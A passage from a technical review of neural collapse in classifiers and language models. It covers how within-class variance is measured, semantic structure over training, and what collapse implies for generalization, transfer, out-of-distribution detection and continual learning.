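Dividing by an extra squared distance gives close pairs more weight, but it also makes the measure depend on the scale of the features. Variances and squared distances both have units of length squared, so ordinary CDNV is a pure number, while the distance-weighted version has units of one over length squared. In the three-class example of earlier sections, ordinary CDNV is 0.058 and the distance-weighted version is 0.0049. Multiplying every feature by 10 leaves ordinary CDNV at 0.058 but reduces the distance-weighted version to 0.000049.

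Abrahao withdrew a result because feature dimension had inflated it. The earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, which also contained the mistaken simplex claim, reported that the spread within categories of tokens improved 145-fold from small models to large ones and that ranking the models by this spread matched their ranking by predictive quality exactly. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to feature dimension alone, since the smallest Pythia model (Pythia is a family of openly released language models) has 512 dimensions and the largest has 4,096, which is 8 times as many, and 8² is 64. By the unit argument, a factor of 64 requires feature lengths that grow in proportion to d. If the individual entries merely keep their typical size, lengths grow with √d and the factor is 8. In either case, the trend vanishes with ordinary CDNV, which was 4.6 for the smallest Pythia model and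 8.1 for the largest, so the spread was, if anything, worse in the larger model.

To show that the trend was real, Abrahao offered a control that grouped tokens by part of speech instead of by clustering. The control used the same distance-weighted measure and had the same fault.

The unit problem also bears on the 2024 trend, though this is an inference that neither paper draws. Wu and Papyan report that the lengths of their class means grew with width and training, and only slightly with depth. Longer class means are usually further apart, so the distance-weighted CDNV would have fallen in the same pattern even if the spread had stayed the same relative to the distances. In their most trained model, the centred class means had an average length of 107 and the distance-weighted CDNV averaged 0.00018. If the means are roughly perpendicular and both figures use the same scale, the squared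 distance between two means is about 23,000 and the ordinary CDNV is about 4. The spread would then be several times the squared distance, which is far too large to count as collapse.

This estimate is rough, because an average over pairs depends heavily on the closest ones. Despite the unit problem, part of the trend may be real, because agreement with the nearest-mean rule also improved with model size, and rescaling all the features does not change that agreement. Recomputing ordinary CDNV on the same models would show how much of the fall in variability remains.

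### Where the variance lies

Abrahao replaced the faulty measure with shares of variance, which have no units. The method sorts tokens into categories and splits the total variance of the features exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_c n_c s_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c\,\|\mu_c-\nu_{g(c)}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_g N_g\,\|\nu_g-\bar h\|^2$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of contexts labelled with token $c$, $\nu_g$ is the average feature of category $g$, $N_g$ is the number of contexts in that category and $\bar h$ is the average of all features. The first part is the spread among contexts with the same next token, the second is the spread among tokens in the same category, and the third is the spread among categories.

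Abrahao measured these parts in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. The features came from the next-to-last layer, and k-means clustering grouped the class means into ten categories. The table covers seven of the models.

| Model | Within tokens | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
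| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, between 79% and 91% of the variance lies within tokens, which corresponds to a trace ratio, weighted by token frequency, of roughly 4 to 11. Collapsed image classifiers can have trace ratios below 0.01. The exception among the language models is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost along a single line.

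The share between categories does not change consistently with model size. Its rank correlation with parameter count is −0.46 in Pythia, +0.80 in GPT-2 and −0.50 in Qwen2.5. The results also barely changed when Abrahao went from about 500 frequent tokens to about 25,000. Larger models therefore do not appear to be closer to collapse, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The categories call for some caution, since k-means finds clusters in any cloud of points. Abrahao compared the models' features with random Gaussian points with the same covariance but no linguistic content. The clusters in the real features were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as distinct as those in the random points, with distinctness measured against shuffled groupings. Abrahao regards these ratios as lower bounds, because copying the covariance also copies some of the structure that the categories create.

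Weight decay affects the categories according to how many different tokens they contain, not how often those tokens occur. For a category g with |g| tokens and average weight vector $\bar w_g$,

$$\sum_{c\in g}\|w_c\|^2 = |g|\,\|\bar w_g\|^2 + \sum_{c\in g}\|w_c-\bar w_g\|^2$$

Weight decay therefore penalizes a long average vector more heavily in a category with many tokens. In a simplified model with two categories, Abrahao proves that the length of a category's average vector is inversely proportional to the decay on that category, and so to its token count. In four pretrained models, larger categories tended to have shorter average vectors in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of categories. The relation was much weaker than inverse proportionality, and Abrahao did not train models with different weight decay to check whether decay causes it.

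### An information floor on within-category spread

Residual variability can look like unfinished collapse. Abrahao argues instead that the model needs it to store the context, and proves a lower bound for the simplest case. Take a category of two tokens, a and b, such as "he" and "she". Given that one of the two comes next, the model's probability for a is

$$q(h) = \sigma(\langle w_a-w_b,\,h\rangle), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

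up to a constant inside the brackets. Let $\bar q$ be the average of q over the category's contexts, R the length of $w_a-w_b$, and D the total variance of the category's features. The conditional information I is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(h) from $\bar q$, which measures how much the context tells the model about which of the two tokens comes next. Then

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

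The proof joins three inequalities:

1. The divergence is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/(\bar q(1-\bar q))$, so the variance of q is at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$.
2. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the variance of the score difference $\langle w_a-w_b,h\rangle$ is at least 16 times the variance of q.
3. The variance along one direction cannot exceed the total variance, so the variance of the score difference is at most $R^2D$.

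Suppose that half of the contexts favour "he" with probability 0.9 and the other half favour "she" with probability 0.9. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5, I is 0.37 nats and the floor is 1.47/R². The two groups of contexts need score differences of +2.20 and −2.20, and the smallest variance that produces them is 4.83/R², about three times the floor. If the context made no difference to the choice, I and the floor would both be zero, because the classifier's weights alone can express a fixed preference for one token.

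In this example, ambiguous contexts prevent NC1, the collapse of each token's features to their own mean. If the model's probabilities match the text, "she" follows a tenth of the contexts that favour "he", so the examples of each token fall at both points, in a ratio of 9 to 1. As a result, 36% of the variance lies within tokens and 64% between the two token means. If the context always determined the token, each token's features could lie at a single point, and all the variance would be between tokens. The floor prevents the tokens of a category from merging, but it does not prevent NC1. Abrahao presents the floor as the reason within-class variability persists in language models, but it cannot by itself account for the 79–91% of variance that lies within tokens.

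Abrahao's measurements fit this narrower reading. The spread between the token means of a category rose with the category's conditional information in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, across four models, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.85. The total variance within a category had no consistent relation to conditional information. To rule out a circular result, Abrahao grouped the tokens by part of speech and used the conditional information from one model to predict the spread in another. The correlation was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of models, with a median of 0.76.

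Abrahao also checked the score differences directly for 286 pairs of tokens, and none fell below the floor. This adds little support because the inequality is already proved. The median variance was 21 times the floor, so the floor is a poor guide to the size of the spread. For categories of more than two tokens, the floor is only a conjecture, and Abrahao expects it to be weaker by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 for a category of 500 tokens.

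### Does semantic structure dissolve during training?

In the simplex, every class is equally far from every other, regardless of meaning. This is puzzling for language models, which represent related words and contexts as similar. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so each has a single label and no shared next tokens link it to similar contexts. The theory for such data predicts a geometry that depends only on the labels.

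They studied the puzzle with three artificial languages whose hidden structure they knew in advance. In the first, each of 800 inputs consists of an arbitrary identifier, a shade such as dark red and a variety of shape such as small circle. The label is one of eight combinations of colour and shape, such as "red circle". They trained small transformers on this task for 10,000 epochs. At each stage of training, they took the inner products between all pairs of features and correlated them with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity is the number of attributes two inputs share. In the label pattern, it depends only on whether the labels match.

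By epoch 30, the largest model's features followed the semantic pattern, with red circles closer to red squares than to blue squares. This pattern later faded as the features moved towards the simplex. Larger models developed the semantic pattern more fully and later moved closer to the simplex, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the early semantic pattern.

The other two languages resemble natural language more, and the structure did not disappear completely in either. The second has a fixed sentence template and unequal category frequencies, and some irregular structure remained at the end of training. In the third, a nested grammar determines which earlier word controls the answer. The semantic pattern was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, most clearly in networks with 8 or 16 dimensions.

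A simpler model, which adds up one learned vector per input token and scales the sum to length 1, reproduces the same sequence. Inputs that share a token share a vector, so an update for one input also moves the others. Under some conditions on the starting point, *Structure Before Collapse* proves that the first training step pushes the features towards the semantic pattern, and that any global minimum has the label pattern. Without the scaling to length 1, the model converges to a semantic geometry instead.

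Abrahao disputes that this ending applies to real language models, having tracked the share of variance that lies between categories across saved training checkpoints of Pythia models. The share started near 3%, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. By steps 4,000 to 32,000 it had fallen to about 6%. It then recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes, including the 160-million-parameter model, where it went from 6.5% to 11.4%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered only slightly, and Pythia-1B kept declining, which Abrahao cannot explain.

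Abrahao set four criteria for success before repeating the analysis on OLMo-2, another open model, and the results met three of them. The share between categories was 20.1% after about a billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion.

Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the class means of the final checkpoint, so they suit late checkpoints better than those in the middle of training, which can make the share appear to recover. The part-of-speech grouping does not have this bias. On OLMo-2 it gave the same shape, with a peak of 12.8%, a minimum of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%, so the recovery in that model is unlikely to be an artefact of the clustering. The share can also fall because the variance within tokens grows while the categories stay just as far apart, so the decline need not mean that the model lost semantic structure.

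Other studies of real checkpoints also find structure that forms early and lasts, although they examine vocabulary vectors, one per token, rather than the features of contexts. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared distances between these vectors with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the agreement peaked at around 15% of training, and for the grammatical categories it then levelled off. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the unembedding. In Pythia-160M, all 35 were recognisable by step 1,000, and the median accuracy at the end of training was 87%, where chance is 50%.

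Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the effective rank of features in OLMo and Pythia models also reverses direction, collapsing rapidly early on and then expanding substantially. They attribute this to uneven token frequencies and a feature dimension far smaller than the vocabulary. Effective rank does not separate variance due to categories from other variance, so it cannot be used to choose between the two accounts.

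The two results conflict less than they seem to because the training conditions differ. The artificial languages have unambiguous labels, and the networks see the same examples thousands of times. Under these conditions, theory predicts a geometry that depends only on the labels. Pretrained models have ambiguous contexts, far more tokens than dimensions and only a few passes over the data. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open whether their results extend to training on fresh text, and note that short contexts often have several possible next tokens. There is good evidence that semantic structure in real language models persists to the end of training. It is less certain that this structure also regularly recovers after an early decline, because the evidence comes from one method and two model families, with an unexplained exception.

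## What collapse says about generalization, transfer and unfamiliar inputs

The 2020 study proposed that neural collapse improves performance on new data, and its networks gained a median of 0.35 percentage points of test accuracy during the terminal phase. Later work disputes the link. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure collapse on the training images, others on new images of the same classes, and others on images of classes the network never learned.

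### Collapse on training data and on test data

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines three kinds of variability collapse, all for training that continues without limit on a training set of fixed size.

- **Training collapse:** the features of all training examples of a class converge to one point.
- **Weak test collapse:** the feature of every new example converges to one of K points, not necessarily the point of its own class.
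- **Strong test collapse:** the feature of every new example converges to the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because it would let us extract the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten images. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, for example if extra layers replaced each feature with a code for the predicted class. To reach it, however, ordinary training would have to map a continuous range of inputs onto exactly K points.

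Collapse on the training set does occur, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for accuracy on new data. A network could collapse its training set perfectly and still classify all other inputs at random. Networks trained for less than one pass over a very large dataset never fit their training data, yet they can match the accuracy of networks that do.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets and computed the trace ratio on both training and test images. The test ratio never became negligible and stayed far above the training ratio. They then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 and stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁶. With more images, the test ratio fell but the training ratio rose, so picking the network with the most collapsed training features would have meant picking the one trained on the least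 data. Hui and colleagues expect the training ratio to reach zero for every dataset size if training never stops, so its rise may reflect finite training time.

### When collapse carries over

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse does extend to new examples and even to new classes. Their argument uses class-distance normalized variance (CDNV). If $\hat V$ is the CDNV of two classes on the training data and V its value over all possible examples of those classes, then with high probability

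$$V \le (\hat V + B)(1+A)^2$$

A and B come from the error in estimating each class's mean and average squared length from n examples. These errors shrink roughly as 1/√n. The bound divides them by the distance between the class means, or its square, so it is useful only when there are many examples per class and the means stay well apart.

The proof for new classes treats each class as a data point drawn at random from a population of classes. The average CDNV between new classes can exceed the average between training classes by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes. This result requires the new classes to come from the same population and every pair of class means to stay at least some minimum distance apart.

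A small CDNV then limits the error of a classifier built from a few labelled examples. With K new classes and n examples of each, the nearest-mean rule has an expected error of at most

$$16(K-1)\,V\,\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

For five classes, five examples per class and a CDNV of 0.01, the bound is 77%, which is nearly useless. If each class scatters symmetrically around its mean, the 1 in the brackets becomes 1/d, and with d = 512 dimensions the bound falls to 13%.

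Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 5 and 60 classes, froze the features, and fitted linear classifiers to small tasks with five unseen classes. Training on more classes raised the CDNV on the training classes but lowered it on the unseen classes, where accuracy also improved. The CDNV was usually still much higher on the unseen classes than on the training classes.

The two sets of results are compatible. Galanti and colleagues show that spread on new data shrinks as the training set grows, while Hui and colleagues show that it does not shrink to zero when the training set is fixed, however long training continues. Hui and colleagues use the word "collapse" only for spread that shrinks to zero as training continues on a fixed training set.

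Galanti and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggest that the last stage of training can hurt transfer. They compared networks from epochs 90–100 with networks chosen from the first 60 epochs for their accuracy on the training classes' test data. They chose the earlier networks to avoid overfitting to the training classes at the smallest learning rate. The earlier networks had higher transfer accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

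### Late generalization

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves suddenly. Because fitting the training data and generalizing happen at different times, researchers can see which of them collapse accompanies.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, attribute the delay to collapse. They divide all features by the length of the longest one and let v be the resulting variance of a class over all possible examples. Let m be the distance from the origin to the class mean, measured along the direction that separates the class's weight vector from that of a wrong class. If m is positive, the probability that the wrong class gets the higher score is at most

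$$\frac{1}{1+m^2/v}$$

For m = 0.3, reducing v from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this bound from 50% to 10%. Another theorem limits the difference between v and the training-set variance to an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, so collapse on the training data can also reduce v.

The delay comes from weight decay. Building on Jacot and colleagues' analysis of wide networks, Sakamoto and Sato show that with learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting the training data takes on the order of 1/η steps, while reducing the within-class variance takes on the order of 1/(ηλ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.01, collapse could take about a hundred times as long as fitting the data. The theorem assumes squared error, a smooth activation function and a particular starting condition.

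A test of this account used a four-layer network trained on MNIST with AdamW, with initial weights eight times the usual size to produce grokking. Within-class variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the training data. Stronger weight decay made both the fall in variance and the rise in test accuracy happen sooner.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, instead conclude that generalization requires flatness but not neural collapse. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Their clustering measure, a variant of CDNV, was already falling while the network was still memorizing. Relative flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the last layer's weights move slightly, improved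 only around the time the network began to generalize.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that kept each class spread out, and test accuracy did not change. Penalizing flatness delayed generalization in image classifiers and language models, even on tasks where grokking does not usually occur. They also proved that full collapse implies relative flatness under standard assumptions, which may explain why the two often appear together.

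The intervention is stronger evidence than the matching curves on MNIST, and it shows that networks can generalize without tight training clusters. This is consistent with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, under which a small variance over all possible examples is sufficient for low error but not necessary. A class can be widely scattered in directions that do not affect the classifier. The timing in the two studies may also differ because they use different measures. CDNV falls when class means move apart, whereas Sakamoto and Sato's measure divides by the longest feature and ignores the distances between means. Neither study settles whether collapse causes grokking in general.

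### What collapse discards

A classifier needs only the class of each input, but another task may need details that vary within a class. Sakamoto and Sato bound how much of that detail the features can retain. They add a little Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the rescaled features, since an exact continuous feature can contain infinite information. Each noisy feature then carries at most v/(2σ²) of information about its input beyond what the label gives, where v is here the average within-class variance. If v is zero over all inputs, the feature carries no information about the input beyond its class.

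Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, which maps every new image to one of two points. A classifier trained on those features to distinguish the original ten classes can assign only one class to each point, so it labels at most 20% of images correctly. Galanti and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because the five classes in each group have the same mean.

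Hui and colleagues also ran a version of this experiment, training a ResNet18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to separate animals from vehicles and saving copies of the network along the way. They then fine-tuned each copy on 10,000 other images to recognise the eight original classes. Copies with more collapsed training features reached lower accuracy. A smaller experiment, with only 100 test images, gave the same result for a network that first sorted digits into odd and even and then learned all ten. However, the more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so the experiments do not separate collapse from other effects of long training.

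*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* measured the NC1 score on both the source and target datasets. It trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-100 with five levels of data augmentation and five strengths of adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images). It then froze the features and fitted linear classifiers to CIFAR-10 and to photographs of aircraft, textures and pets.

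A higher NC1 score on the source data went with better transfer to CIFAR-10, but only up to a score of about 1. In another set of experiments the trend continued beyond 2, so there is no general best value. The trend must end somewhere, because an untrained network's features are highly varied but barely separate the classes. In Xu and Liu's temperature experiments, more spread on the source data also went with better transfer.

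On new data the relation was reversed, with lower NC1 scores on CIFAR-10 going with higher accuracy on all four tasks in a nearly linear relation. This also held for publicly available ImageNet models and for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The two findings are consistent, because a low score on the source data means the network has discarded variation within the source classes, while a low score on new data means the remaining variation separates the new classes.

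The study also conjectured that fine-tuning works best when it collapses the last layer's features as much as possible on the new training data, but its results do not fully support this. The table shows three methods applied to a pretrained ResNet50. Partial fine-tuning adjusts one block and adds a shortcut from it to the last layer, changing about 7% of the weights.

| Method | Aircraft: accuracy | Aircraft: NC1 score | Pets: accuracy | Pets: NC1 score |
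|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 44.8% | 19.84 | 90.9% | 1.49 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 72.6% | 1.23 | 92.1% | 0.39 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | 0.25 | 86.3% | 0.12 |

On aircraft, the most collapsed features gave the highest accuracy. On pets, full fine-tuning gave the lowest score, meaning the most collapse, but also the lowest accuracy, which suggests overfitting. This probably happened because fine-tuning changes what the score measures. Frozen features have never been fitted to the new images, so their score resembles a test score. After fine-tuning, the score measures collapse on the training images and no longer shows how well the network will handle other pictures.

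### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even a photograph of a kind of object absent from its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs. Collapse should make this easier, because inputs from known classes then occupy small regions around K regularly spaced points, leaving most of the feature space empty. The within-class detail that collapse discards matters less here, since the detector only has to determine whether an input belongs to any known class.

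A standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature h lies from a class mean relative to the usual scatter in each direction:

$$d_k(h) = (h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)$$

The detector flags an input if its smallest distance is large. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that known inputs tend to have one small distance and many large, similar ones, whereas the distances of unfamiliar inputs are more even. They therefore add the variance of the K distances, multiplied by a tuned constant, to the detector's score.

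A short calculation with ordinary squared distances shows what the variance measures. Suppose the centred class means $m_k$ form a simplex, all with length r, and measure h from the global mean. Then $\|h-m_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + r^2 - 2\langle h, m_k\rangle$, where only the last term depends on the class, and the variance over the classes is

$$4\,h^\top\Sigma_B h = \frac{4r^2}{K-1}\,\|Ph\|^2$$

P projects onto the class-mean subspace. For features scaled to length 1, as in MahaVar, the variance is proportional to the share of the feature's squared length that lies in that subspace. The variance is therefore low for an unfamiliar input with much of its length outside the subspace, but this term can miss an unfamiliar input that lies inside it. Kim and Yoon found that known inputs had a larger average share inside the subspace in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many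 feature dimensions as classes.

They compared detectors on standard benchmarks using AUROC, the probability that a known input scores higher than an unfamiliar one (50% is chance). The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector mistakes for known when it accepts 95% of known inputs.

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet | Unfamiliar inputs accepted, ImageNet |
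|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 89.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.1% | 66.9% | 80.2% | 62.9% |
| The same, on features of length 1 | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 44.7% |

Most of the improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance comes from scaling the features to length 1. The variance adds about one point on ImageNet and reaches only 59.9% on its own.

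Kim and Yoon report that the gain from the variance depends on the ratio of feature dimensions to classes. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.19 points for ResNet-50 (ratio 2.05), 1.20 for Swin-B (1.02) and 0.30 for ViT-B (0.77), which has too few feature dimensions to fit a simplex. The Swin-B result is harder to explain by the geometry above. Its class means can span 999 of the 1,024 dimensions, leaving only 25 outside that subspace, yet it gained about as much as ResNet-50. The comparison covers only three networks, which also differ in design, so the ratio may not be the cause.

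*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four image datasets as the known data. No detector was best everywhere. The VGG networks were strongly collapsed, with NC3 scores of 0.03 to 0.13, and the transformers were much less so, with scores of 0.85 to 1.27. Detectors based on class means and decision boundaries did well on the VGG networks, especially for inputs very unlike the training data. On the transformers, detectors that measure how poorly a low-dimensional subspace reconstructs a feature did better.

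Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. The link persisted after controlling for accuracy on known classes. The evenness of the angles between the classifier's weight vectors was the measurement most closely tied to the rankings, ahead of the NC1 score.

The study then used eight collapse measurements to predict a shortlist of good detectors. After the predictor was trained on VGG-13 networks, its shortlists for ResNet-18 networks lost 55–80% less performance, relative to the best detector, than the strongest single fixed choice did. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. Collapse measurements can therefore help choose a detector within a family of similar networks, but there is little evidence that the method works more widely.

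Detection and adaptation can also benefit from opposite geometries. The study cites experiments in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse helped detection but hurt generalization to unfamiliar data.

### Old classes in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns a sequence of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy, replay, keeps a small buffer of old examples and mixes them into later training. *Heads collapse, features stay* (December 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is a drop in the network's own accuracy on old tasks. Deep forgetting is a drop in the accuracy of a linear classifier newly fitted to the network's frozen features, which means the features separate the old classes less well.

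The study trained ResNets and vision transformers on sequences of tasks from three image datasets, with buffers of different sizes. Small buffers prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting remained until the buffer held a large share of the old data. The gap between the two was much smaller when each task had its own classifier. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very small buffers.

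Without replay, old classes came to resemble unfamiliar inputs. Soon after a new task began, their means had almost no component in the subspace spanned by the current class means. The part that still distinguished them lay outside that subspace, where the classifier's updates no longer affected it and weight decay slowly shrank it toward zero. In the study's model, a learning rate η and weight decay λ multiply this part by 1 − ηλ at each step. With the study's settings for CIFAR-100 (η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001), 37% of it would remain after 100,000 steps.

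Replay keeps part of the old classes inside the subspace. The study models a share π of an old class's features as collapsed and the rest as unfamiliar. It proves that the ratio of the squared distance between two old classes to their variance, which is half the reciprocal of CDNV, then settles at a level proportional to π²/(1−π)² instead of falling to zero.

The classifier fails on old classes because it trains only on the few examples of them stored in the buffer. These examples collapse around their own average, which need not be close to the true mean of the class, and many decision boundaries separate them equally well. Most of those boundaries misclassify some of the old examples outside the buffer, which are more spread out. To test this explanation, the study built linear classifiers from the true means and covariances of the old classes, then replaced these with estimates from the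 buffer. The estimates understated the number of directions in which a class varies and overstated the length of its mean. Using both estimates lowered accuracy below that of the original network.

A classifier can therefore fail despite a low NC1 score on the training data, and small buffers make low scores easy to obtain. A high score can also accompany reduced forgetting. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (November 2026) tracked networks over 30 tasks under four training methods. Elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced forgetting, but its NC1 score rose above that of a network trained on all tasks at once. Under all four methods, the classifier's weight vectors drifted away from the class means. The angles between class means changed little, but the means' lengths became uneven.

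The last layer's score also doesn't fully describe the layers before it. Hui and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first hidden layer least. Earlier layers may therefore keep detail that the final features have lost. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* fitted linear classifiers to each block of a network trained on ImageNet. The best block for CIFAR-10 was the one with the lowest NC1 score on CIFAR-10, which is not always the last block.
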